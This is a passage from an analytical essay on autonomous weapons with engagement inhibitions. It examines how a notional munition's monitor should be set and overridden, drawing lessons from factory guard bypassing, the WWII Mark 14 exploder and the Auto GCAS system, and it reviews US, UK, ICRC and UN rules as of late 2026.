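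But a commander can't sensibly take responsibility for a judgement hidden in software. Anyone who moves the notional monitor from the loose setting to the standard one is implicitly judging that a wrong attack is at least ten times as bad as a forgone one. The manufacturer could state this ratio beside each setting, with the base rate used to calculate it.

### One fixed limit or several?

There are good reasons to be wary of letting the limit vary with the mission, even if it seems natural when the consequences vary so much.

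A single limit is easier to test. If visibility, light and terrain each had three possible settings, engineers would have to check 27 combinations. If each combination needed the 300 or so wrong choices calculated earlier, they would need about 8,100 in total.

A fixed limit is also harder to relax under pressure. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that in training exercises, air defence units that had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. Engineers who set a limit months earlier, away from the fighting, aren't affected that way. The Army also told the office that troops can't switch doctrine on and off. The experience of the *Stark*'s crew showed how dangerous a weapon in the wrong mode can be.

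However, a fixed limit will often fit the mission badly. Many friendly-fire incidents in the Gulf War happened when someone fired quickly at a target that posed no immediate danger. Stricter rules might have prevented some of those deaths, although the Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that fighting more slowly could have let the Iraqi army escape encirclement. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* points out that a system can be less reliable than its rivals on average and still be the most reliable in a particular environment. A limit based on average performance could therefore be too strict in one environment and too loose in another.

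*Out of the Loop* (2013), a law journal article that defends autonomous weapons, considers a similar choice about how many civilian deaths a weapon may risk when it attacks a real target. It concludes that a preset maximum must be either very conservative or adjustable. For example, people might set the maximum at one civilian for each enemy tank. If even one death would be too many at that stage of the war, the commander would not use the weapon. If the maximum were adjustable, people could change it before launch, or remotely while the weapon searches.

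A commander can always be stricter than a fixed limit by not launching, which answers part of the objection to fixed limits. But that doesn't help a commander who needs a looser limit. If a missile is about to hit a ship, firing a gun outside its validated conditions may well be better than doing nothing, even if nobody knows the gun's error rate in those conditions.

The article also predicts that weapons will eventually adjust the figure themselves, for instance by accepting more civilian harm when they find a concentration of tanks. This would be risky with a learned recognizer. If haze makes six tractors look like a concentration of tanks, the munition will relax its limit because of the same error the limit should guard against.

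A reasonable compromise for the notional munition is a fixed outer limit, based on testing, with two or three stricter settings that a commander can choose before launch. Holding fire does more harm when a mission is urgent, but urgency is not evidence of how well the recognizer works in haze. The case for a looser setting is stronger for a ship's gun, provided that a named person selects the setting and the display shows that it is active.

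### Can an enemy make the weapon hold fire?

An enemy who knows which conditions make a weapon hold fire can try to create them instead of waiting for fog, as in the earlier harbour example, and this changes the base rate. The idea is older than machine learning: the Office of Technology Assessment warned that an enemy who could imitate a friendly IFF reply could get through a force's defences. Militaries encrypt the signals for this reason.

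The effect on the notional munition depends on what the enemy changes. Suppose the enemy puts half of the 1,000 opportunities outside the limits, in conditions that actually impair the recognizer. The monitor then prevents 90 wrong attacks and 385 sound ones. The break-even ratio falls to 4.3, which makes the monitor more worthwhile, but the enemy still benefits because the munition forgoes 268 more sound attacks than before.

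Suppose the enemy trips the monitor in half of the 900 cases inside the limits without affecting the recognizer. The monitor then blocks 522 sound attacks and still only 18 wrong ones, a ratio of 29 to 1. A designer can reduce this problem by choosing a monitor that responds only to conditions that impair the recognizer.

There seems to be no public measurement of provoked inhibition in a weapon, but researchers have studied it in other systems. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor that checks software for scheduling industrial maintenance and passes suspicious cases to a person. The researchers set it to trip on no more than 5% of normal readings on average, and in tests on simulated engine data it tripped on 2.7%. When they simulated an attacker who altered the sensor data to cause needless alarms, it tripped on 96% of cases. The 5% limit was guaranteed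 only for normal data. An enemy would rarely have such direct access to a weapon's sensor data, so the 96% figure doesn't carry over to the battlefield, but neither does a false-alarm rate from peaceful trials.

Common ways of scoring such systems can hide false inhibition. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) notes that several earlier studies counted a classifier's rejection of any altered image as a success, even if the alteration was slight. One such classifier could be made to abstain on 99.3% of the test images by very small alterations. If a weapon's test team used the same scoring, it would count false inhibitions caused by such small changes as successes.

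The runway study relies on an assumption that is reasonable for airliners but can fail in war. In the heaviest simulated fog, the image checks of Dario and colleagues rejected about 95% of images, although the detector was still right on 71% of them. The researchers considered high rejection rates acceptable for such images because such images are rare in practice. Airliners don't face an enemy trying to keep them from landing. In war, conditions that stop a weapon from firing may become common once the enemy notices their effect, and *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024) predicts that countermeasures against military AI will spread as its use grows.

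Training models on deliberately altered images may help a little. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) studied attackers who raise a model's uncertainty to overload whatever handles its doubtful cases. Models trained this way gave attackers a narrower range of uncertainty to exploit. However, the experiments used standard collections of photographs, and a model with a narrower range may still abstain needlessly.

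An unusual number of alarms can also reveal an attack. Arunkumar and colleagues describe forced abstention as "loud", because an operator can compare the alarm rate with the normal one. The notional monitor normally trips on 13.5% of opportunities, or about seven in 50, so 25 in 50 would be a clear sign that something had changed. It wouldn't show whether the cause was the enemy or the weather. Nor should the munition respond by relaxing its limit, since an enemy could then provoke alarms to remove the protection. (False alarms can also make people distrust or abandon a detector, as *RedHerring Attack* (2025) points out.)

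It is usually better to reduce what the enemy gains by provoking an inhibition. If the munition can return and fly again, the enemy gains only a delay. A ship can rely on a second defence with a different kind of sensor, so that the same conditions don't stop both. Designers can also calculate the threshold for several base rates, including one that a capable enemy might create, and check whether the same setting makes sense for all of them.

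## Why are weapon safeties overridden or disabled?

A crew that sees its weapon hold fire without good reason may switch the monitor off. At its standard setting, the notional munition's monitor blocks 135 attacks in 1,000 opportunities, and 117 of those attacks would have been sound. Each time a sound attack is blocked, the unit immediately loses a target, and its own soldiers may be in danger as a result. The other 18 blocks prevent attacks on the wrong object, such as a farmer's tractor, but the unit rarely finds out because the object is left unharmed.

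A crew can therefore conclude from experience that a useful monitor doesn't help. After the monitor has blocked ten attacks, there is about a one in four chance that all ten blocks were mistaken. The crew may also weigh the errors differently from the people who chose the setting. Under fire, it may consider a wrong attack less than 6.5 times as bad as a forgone one, which puts it below the break-even ratio calculated earlier.

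No military seems to have published figures on how often crews disable weapon safeties. The best numbers come from factories.

### Machine guards in German factories

Many industrial machines have guards, such as a door that stops a lathe when someone opens it. In *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) surveyed about 1,000 safety experts in Germany and examined about 200 machines. DGUV, the umbrella organization of German accident insurers, publishes the full results. On average, 940 respondents estimated that workers had disabled just under 37% of guards, either permanently or for certain tasks. The companies' own safety specialists estimated just under a third.

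The main reason was time. Asked an open-ended question about why people disable guards, respondents mentioned faster work, time pressure or higher output in 43% of their answers. On roughly 30 to 40% of the machines where someone had disabled a guard for automatic running or setting up, workers had no safe way to do the job with the guard in place.

Operators also saw less added danger than inspectors and safety specialists did, rating it 2.5 on average, compared with 4.2, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers attribute this to experience, because a person who has done something 1,000 times without harm comes to believe that harm never happens. Accidents or near misses had occurred on about a fifth of the machines, though the disabled guard was not necessarily the cause.

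A munition's crew could have a stronger incentive to disable a monitor than a lathe operator has to disable a guard, because the crew mostly risks other people's lives while the operator risks their own hand. Military discipline may counteract this.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later survey of 839 people, estimated that workers had disabled guards on 27% of machines. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier, higher one, because the survey counted machines instead of guards and covered more industries. In wood and metal companies the figure was almost 40%. Managers' behaviour seems to matter. Where managers tolerated the practice, workers had disabled guards on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere, and respondents were twice as likely to report that it had caused an accident. This is only a correlation, and managers may be more tolerant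 where the guards are worse.

### The Mark 14's magnetic exploder

American submarine crews in the Second World War disabled the magnetic trigger in the Mark 6 exploder of their main torpedo, the Mark 14. The trigger was supposed to set off the warhead beneath an enemy ship's keel, where the hull had no armour. Although the trigger was not a safety, the case illustrates how crews treat automation that fails outside its tested conditions.

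The exploder sensed how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. In May 1926, engineers fired two live torpedoes at an old submarine off Newport, Rhode Island. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the first passed underneath without exploding and the second broke the submarine in two. The Navy never repeated such a test before the war. Its other tests were mostly at one magnetic latitude, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. A ship's magnetic signal varies in strength with latitude, so those tests gave little evidence of how the exploder would behave across the Pacific.

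In combat, some torpedoes exploded up to 50 feet before reaching the target. This spared the target and revealed that a submarine was nearby. Crews believed about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau estimated no more than 2%. Neither figure was reliable, because an early explosion could look like a hit through a periscope.

One submarine's experience couldn't show which rate was right. A crew that fired 20 torpedoes had an 88% chance of at least one early explosion at the higher rate and a 33% chance at the lower rate, so many crews would have seen the exploder fail even if the Bureau was right.

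The Bureau suggested that torpedoes travel 700 yards before arming, instead of 450, to reduce early explosions. Commanders in the Pacific rejected this, perhaps because it would have ruled out the closest shots. According to NavWeaps, many captains left port with the magnetic trigger active, as ordered, and deactivated it once out of sight of land. In 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines and destroyers to deactivate the trigger. *Torpedoes* dates the order to 24 July, but the U.S. Naval Institute and The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective* both give 24 June.

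The crews were probably right to distrust the magnetic trigger. Premature explosions ceased without it, and heavier use of the torpedo's contact trigger soon exposed a separate fault there. Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, an experienced torpedo designer, kept his submarines using the magnetic trigger into 1944, partly because he feared that the Navy would otherwise abandon magnetic triggers altogether. The crews' distrust, however, continued after its cause was gone. Modified exploders were available by the autumn of 1943, but Pacific crews wouldn't use them, even in the northern latitudes for which the Bureau had designed the device. NavWeaps reports that some distrust of magnetic exploders remained 30 years after the war.

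Munition designers could face the same problem. If the first version of a monitor trips too often, crews may keep disabling the monitor even after engineers fix it.

### Do people stop believing false alarms?

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore true ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect, but this doesn't always happen. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of a possible collision. About 45% were false, with a range of 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that the unanswered alerts included true ones or that these controllers reacted more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded.

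The controllers could judge for themselves from their radar screens whether two aircraft were converging. When a conflict was harder to visualize, they complied less with the alerts and relied more on the system to warn them. A munition's operator is closer to the harder case, because haze that makes the recognizer fail may not look serious on a screen.

False alarms can be far more common than this. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 alerts that a West African system issued over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. The two true alerts were too few to show whether controllers had begun to ignore true ones.

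According to Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people would do better without an aid that is less than about 75% reliable. Citing earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Wickens and Dixon, they note that people may keep depending on such an aid even when ignoring it would improve their results. Trusting a poor aid too much can therefore be a danger, as well as distrust.

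The 75% figure is hard to apply to a weapon because reliability depends on what counts as a correct answer. The notional monitor correctly identifies whether the munition is inside its limits on 945 of 1,000 opportunities, so its manufacturer could call it 94.5% reliable. But 87% of its blocks stop a sound attack, and those are the blocks the crew notices.

An alert also disrupts its user much less than a block does. An air traffic controller can glance at a false alert and carry on, while a crew whose weapon holds fire has to accept the hold or override it. The air traffic study is therefore good evidence that people can tolerate false alerts, but much weaker evidence that they would tolerate weapons that wrongly hold fire.

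### A safety system that pilots accept

Pilots can switch off Auto GCAS, the US Air Force's ground-collision avoidance system described earlier, so it saves lives only if they leave it on.

Its designers ranked three principles, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) list in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
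3. Avoid collision with the ground.

A simple calculation supports putting the system's main purpose last. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes if it were always on, but it interrupts pilots so often that they leave it on only 60% of the time. It would then prevent about 59% of crashes. A version that prevented only 90% but that pilots never switched off would be much more effective.

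The Auto GCAS designers had to define what pilots would consider a nuisance. They used time rather than height, the measure in earlier ground-warning research, because 300 metres is routine in level flight but alarming in a steep dive. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify when a pilot had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

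These flights revealed how late a recovery must begin for pilots not to resent it. The time between that moment and the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground is the "nuisance budget". Suppose pilots usually pull up with two seconds to spare. Auto GCAS can then act at any time in those two seconds without annoying them. If errors in its map and position required a three-second margin, no setting would be both safe and free of nuisance. (These times are invented.)

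Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. The most important reason was that it avoids false alarms. The pilots also liked that it recovers the aircraft much as they would, by levelling the wings and pulling up at 5 g. Two arrows on the cockpit display move together as a recovery approaches, so pilots aren't surprised when the system activates. The group was small and unusual, since these were test pilots with long experience of the system, but later results suggest that it works in ordinary service too.

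The U.S. Air Force says the automatic ground collision avoidance system made 1,670 recoveries without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. That implies a failure rate below about one in 560 in similar conditions, at 95% confidence. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and the total may now be higher. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of jet. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will also receive it.

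Weapon designers can copy some of this. They could ask operators which inhibitions seem unreasonable, and a display could show visibility falling towards the limit before the munition holds fire. Returning control quickly would also help. Auto GCAS interrupts a pilot only briefly, and a munition that resumes its search when the air clears will annoy its crew less than one that disarms itself.

But two of the system's advantages are hard to reproduce. First, it protects the pilot it interrupts, whereas a munition's monitor mainly protects strangers. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, so a pilot has a strong personal reason to leave the system on.

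Second, an aircraft heading for a mountain will hit it unless something changes, so engineers can nearly eliminate needless recoveries by delaying the recovery until late. Waiting doesn't help a munition's monitor in the same way. In the first section's example, even a perfect monitor would block four sound attacks for every wrong one, so the munition has little or no nuisance budget.

A designer might therefore do better with a less sensitive monitor. The loose setting from the previous section prevents 12 wrong attacks and the standard setting prevents 18. If crews always leave the loose one on, the standard one prevents more only if it is on more than two-thirds of the time. It may need to be on even more than that, because crews are most likely to switch a monitor off in haze, when it trips most often and they most need it.

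Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. A commander might likewise launch munitions into doubtful weather, assuming the monitor will catch any problem.

### Should a crew be able to override the monitor?

The main argument for allowing overrides is that the monitor can be wrong. Dirt on a visibility sensor could ground every munition in a unit on a clear day. The operator may also have better information, such as video from a second drone that clearly shows the target. Auto GCAS has a pilot override, according to Defence Blog, even though the system has a better record than any munition's monitor is likely to achieve. The Mark 14's crews would have kept losing targets if they had been unable to deactivate the magnetic trigger.

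An override is useful only if the person using it can tell a mistaken block from a justified one. If the notional munition's crew overrides 60% of all blocks at random, it regains about 70 sound attacks and lets through about 11 wrong ones. That is the same ratio of 6.5 to one as before, so the override has only cancelled part of the monitor's effect.

Now suppose the crew judges better than chance, and overrides 60% of the mistaken blocks but only 30% of the justified ones. It still regains 70 sound attacks and lets through five or six wrong ones, or one for every 13 regained. Overriding is worthwhile only if a wrong attack is less than 13 times as bad as a forgone sound one. The standard setting was the best of the three when a wrong attack was from 10 to about 88 times as bad, so over most of that range even these overrides would do more harm than good.

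In the German surveys, operators saw much less danger than inspectors did, which strengthens the case against overrides. A crew that has never learned of a wrong attack will probably underestimate the danger too.

A military could choose several rules between banning overrides and leaving them to the crew. No public study seems to compare these rules for weapons, so the table relies on the cases above and on general reasoning.

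| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No override | Nobody can switch off the monitor under pressure | A faulty monitor can disable a sound weapon |
| Time limit | The monitor comes back on by itself | It may come back on during an engagement |
| Two people must agree | One person's rash decision isn't enough | It takes time, and both may share a false belief |
| Log and review | Engineers learn where crews distrust the monitor | It comes too late for the first victim |
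| Self-defence only | Crews override only when holding fire is most dangerous | The crew may be wrong about being under attack |

A safety with **no override** suits a munition in flight better than a ship's gun. If a faulty monitor blocks the munition, the unit usually loses one target and can launch another weapon, but if it blocks the gun, the crew may die. A ban on overrides can also encourage people to bypass the safety unofficially, like the factory workers who had no approved way to do their jobs. An unofficial bypass is worse than an approved one because the display doesn't show it. In the 2006 survey, about 5% of operators didn't know that someone had disabled a guard on the machine they were using.

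**A time limit** on overrides, such as 30 minutes, would turn the monitor back on even if the crew forgot. In the factories, when workers had disabled a guard for a particular task, they left it disabled for normal running in 69% of cases. The monitor should come back on between engagements rather than during one, and the display should show the time remaining, because crews can lose track of a weapon's mode, as happened on the USS *Stark*. A crew may also start renewing the override out of habit, which would make it permanent in practice.

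A second person helps most if they have different information. Two people at the same console see the same picture, so they may well make the same mistake. An officer elsewhere with data from another sensor would be a better check, provided the link works. Neither check is practical when a ship's gun has seven seconds to stop a missile.

Logs would have been valuable for the Mark 14, because some captains deactivated the trigger in secret and the Bureau, already struggling with contradictory reports, had no clear record of which torpedoes still used it. If a munition's crews override the visibility limit 40 times in a month, engineers should find out why. The limit may be too strict, a sensor may be faulty, or the crews may be taking risks they don't understand. Crews will be less willing to report overrides honestly if every entry leads to punishment. But if reviews never have consequences,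 they may amount to the kind of tolerance that was associated with more disabled guards in Germany.

Allowing overrides only in self-defence limits them to the situations where they are most justified. However, it doesn't ensure that the threat is real. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also fired in self-defence. The exception would also rarely apply to the notional munition, because the vehicles it searches for are usually no immediate danger to its operator.

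These rules can work together. A ship's captain might enable an override when an attack seems likely, so that the crew needn't find a second person during the attack. The override could then expire after a few hours and leave a record. For the notional munition, letting an operator designate the target while the recognizer stays blocked is better than a full override. The crew can then act on good video from another drone, and an operator who can't identify the target from that video has no good reason to override the monitor.

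## What do law and military policy require?

A crew that overrides its munition's visibility limit, or a manufacturer that never builds one in, may not be breaking any specific rule. The closest thing to a rule about validated conditions is a clause in the US directive on autonomous weapons, which binds only the US military. The law of armed conflict applies to every country, but it was written for attackers who could see, or at least find out, what they were attacking.

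### The American clause

The Department of Defense requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a certain time and area, and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". These limits must be consistent with what the commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't stay within them, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

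For the notional munition, the clause calls for holding fire or reverting to operator designation. It doesn't cover what should happen to a munition that has ended its engagement but is still in the air with a live warhead.

The clause was narrower in the first version of the directive, from 2012.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and environmental and operational constraints |
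| If the weapon can't keep to them | End the engagement or ask an operator | The same |
| If the link to the operator fails | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not choose new targets | No separate rule |

The reference to environmental constraints matters because limits on time and place do not cover haze. If the notional munition had found a "tank" in thick haze, ten minutes after launch and inside its search area, it would have met the only limit in the 2012 clause.

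The newer clause still ties the limits to people's intentions, which may differ from the conditions in which engineers tested the recognizer. Suppose a commander orders the munition to search a valley for 45 minutes and doesn't mention visibility. If haze then cuts visibility to 2 km, one could argue that the engineers' 3 km limit is a relevant constraint and the munition must stop, or that the commander set no such constraint. The first reading makes more sense, and it is consistent with another provision of the directive, under which senior commanders are to use weapons as they were designed and tested to be used. But that provision applies to commanders, who may not know about haze that arrives after launch.

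The clause also leaves the main engineering decisions open. It doesn't specify which conditions count, what threshold to apply, or who or what should measure the conditions, so an operator watching a video feed might be enough. The directive has a senior Pentagon official oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but gives no figures. Its own standard is that unintended engagements should fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A manufacturer could probably defend any of the three monitor settings compared earlier under that standard, although the strict one prevents several times as many sound attacks as the loose one.

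### Lost links and renewed reviews

The current directive has no direct replacement for the 2012 rule on lost communications. It lists degraded communications as a possible cause of failure, and its definitions serve some of the old rule's purpose. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when its link drops would count as an autonomous weapon, so it would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. This is weaker than the old rule because officials can approve such a design. Neither version of the directive prohibits a drone from finishing an attack on a target that its pilot chose before the link failed, as many drones in Ukraine do.

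Officials approve a weapon for particular uses and must review it again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those they approved. Moving the notional munition from temperate farmland to desert would probably require a new review. Retraining its recognizer on more pictures of the same farmland might not, although a retrained recognizer can make new mistakes that its monitor does not detect.

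Before fielding, the officials also check that a "monitoring regime" exists to identify changes in the environment, the data and the way units use the weapon. This seems to mean people who keep track of weapons in service, since the directive elsewhere links such monitoring to decisions about further testing. Such monitoring could reveal that a unit has been flying munitions in haze for a month, but it wouldn't stop a munition in mid-flight.

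The directive may make adding a degraded mode more expensive. Each new mode needs its own testing, and a change in how the weapon moves between modes may mean testing the whole system again. A munition that can search, hold fire, await designation, return or disarm has five modes and up to 20 transitions between them. Designers can rule out most of those transitions, but a munition that only searches and attacks avoids much of this testing.

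Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against missiles and other objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Neither the exemptions nor a waiver removes the duty to end an engagement or consult an operator, which is part of the general policy. The directive does not cover mines.

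### The update due in September 2026

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 could change any of these rules. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, described it as an order to speed up the adoption of AI. The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September, apparently without a new version, so the 2023 wording of the clause on ending engagements still seems to apply.

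Just Security argued in July that the update should mainly clarify definitions, such as how narrowly an operator must define a group of targets. It also noted that American officials have deliberately left the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" vague, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. The same reasoning might explain why the clause names no specific environmental limits. A directive that covers both ship's guns and loitering munitions could hardly set one visibility limit for both, but it could require each programme to write down its own limits and how the weapon enforces them.

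### British guidance on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. The guidance covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, and puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022. Each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for how it uses AI.

The most relevant principle, on reliability, is that systems should perform within acceptable limits and that the ministry should keep reviewing and testing those limits, particularly when a system learns or enters a new setting. That is close to the idea of validated conditions. But like the American monitoring regime, it covers what an organization should do over a system's lifetime and doesn't specify how a munition should respond when haze arrives. British policy also rules out weapons that select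 and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

### The duty to call off an attack

The international rule that most resembles an engagement inhibition is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the attack would probably cause excessive harm to civilians. The article also requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but many of the protocol's targeting rules also bind states as customary law.

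Conditions outside a weapon's validated limits don't by themselves make it apparent that a target is unlawful. In haze, dusk or desert, the notional munition still picks the right object four times out of five. A lawyer could therefore argue that the duty to cancel doesn't apply until someone has evidence about the particular object, such as a video frame that shows a farmer in the cab.

The word "apparent" also leaves open who has to notice. If a munition has no monitor and no data link, nothing becomes apparent to anyone after launch. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. That seems fair to a soldier who has just fired an artillery shell, but it would be perverse if a manufacturer could remove the duty by leaving out the monitor and the wave-off button.

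The duty to verify partly closes this gap because it applies before launch. If a monitor is cheap and reliable, a commander who chooses a munition without one has arguably not done everything feasible. This argument weakens if the only available monitor blocks four sound attacks for every wrong one it stops, since attackers may consider military needs when they decide what is feasible.

### Does a machine's uncertainty count as doubt?

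The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure whether the person is one. If they are unsure whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in military use, they must presume that it isn't.

The second presumption doesn't fit the munition's problem well. Someone who knows an object is a tractor but is unsure whether soldiers are using it must presume they aren't. The wording doesn't clearly apply when the doubt is whether the object is a tractor or a tank, though the rule on people still covers the driver.

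Lawyers disagree about whether a recognizer's low confidence is doubt in this sense. Some think only people can doubt. The GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group, provisionally agreed in its December 2025 draft that the law places obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". On this view, a munition that attacks at 91% confidence has followed an instruction, and the legal question is whether a person was entitled to give it. Others think a weapon can do the same job as a hesitating soldier if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low. *Out of the Loop*, the law journal article that defends autonomous weapons, treats measuring doubt as possible in principle but technically difficult.

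The two views can be combined if a person chooses the threshold before launch and is accountable for it. But the law doesn't set a percentage for that threshold. Britain declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. A one in ten chance of killing a farmer might seem substantial to a court, but less so to a crew that thinks a tank is about to fire on it.

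Confidence scores are also least reliable when doubt matters most, since a recognizer can be badly overconfident in haze. It makes more sense to base doubt on the fact that the weapon has exceeded a validated limit. A person who knows that nobody has tested the recognizer in haze has reason to doubt all its answers there, whatever their scores. An engagement inhibition would then carry out a decision a person made in advance about when to doubt the recognizer. No court seems to have ruled on this argument.

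### The Red Cross's proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out its legal position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the exact target, time or place of each strike. The ICRC therefore concludes that commanders must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, and must allow for relevant changes they could reasonably foresee.

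Haze in a river valley in autumn is foreseeable, so on this argument it can't excuse a commander after a wrong attack. The commander could wait for a better forecast, shorten the flight or rely on a monitor. If the chance of haze arriving in any hour is 10%, a 45-minute search has about an 8% chance of meeting haze, and a 15-minute search has just under a 3% chance. A monitor that detects haze nine times out of ten would reduce the chance of undetected haze on the longer search to less than 1%. A good monitor could therefore reduce this particular risk more than a much shorter flight would, though a shorter flight also reduces exposure to conditions that nobody listed.

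The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, and those whose functioning and effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It also asks for supervision by people who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time or, where necessary, for self-destruction or self-neutralization.

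It isn't clear whether the notional munition would fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons. Engineers have measured its error rate inside its limits but can't explain individual outputs, and outside the limits they can't predict even the error rate. A monitor would strengthen the case for allowing the munition, because it would keep most attacks within the conditions where engineers have measured the error rate. The rule limiting use to places without civilians would matter more in practice, since it would bar the munition from working farmland. The ICRC observes that militaries already use most autonomous weapons where no civilians are present, and that people supervise almost all of them in real time.

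### What the United Nations draft asked for

The expert group's December 2025 draft comes closer than the American directive to requiring a fallback. Under the draft, states should ensure that people can switch off an autonomous weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon has a built-in way to destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself.

Because the draft measure uses the words "and/or", a munition that an operator can switch off by radio satisfies it without any mechanism of its own, even though the operator loses control as soon as jamming cuts the link. A munition with only a self-destruct timer also satisfies it, although the timer wouldn't prevent a wrong attack in the first ten minutes. The draft doesn't specify what should trigger any of these mechanisms and, unlike the amended mines protocol described earlier, it sets no failure rate.

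Other parts of the draft relate more directly to validated conditions. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons if their effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use". It calls for tests of how a weapon's capabilities and effects vary between circumstances, and for states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. That last measure would be a reason to reject a munition that relaxed its visibility limit when it detected an apparent concentration of tanks. It probably wouldn't prevent an engagement inhibition, which only applies limits that people have already set.

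The group changed the text before adopting its final report on 4 September 2026, and public accounts of the changes don't show whether the report kept the line on self-destruction. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing. In another United Nations transcript, the group's chair says of one paragraph he removed that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" risked weakening existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

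### The November 2026 conference

Those negotiations have not begun. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations.

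Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the last night. The proposal for a binding protocol first became a proposal for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words too, and they were gone by 3:30. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News gives a similar account of the outcome.

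### Binding limits or national policy?

Support for a treaty is broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from midway through the conference. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted states ready to use the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations. Austria argued in September that differing national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law.

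Some of the largest military powers resist binding rules. Reuters (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient. Russia told the September meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide how to exercise it, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Turkey, in a statement recorded by the United Nations, said the text's references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards and don't require constant human control of a weapon. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a treaty. Britain and China welcomed the September report and called for further work within the convention, though neither called for binding rules in its statement.

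National policy has practical advantages over a treaty. Limits such as 3 km visibility depend on a particular recognizer and change when engineers retrain it, so a treaty that takes years to negotiate couldn't keep up. A military can also test its own weapons without revealing to an enemy which conditions make them hold fire. But a government can loosen its own policy as quickly as it can tighten it, as the 90-day deadline for the American directive shows. A farmer across the border also can't check whether a foreign military follows its internal rules.

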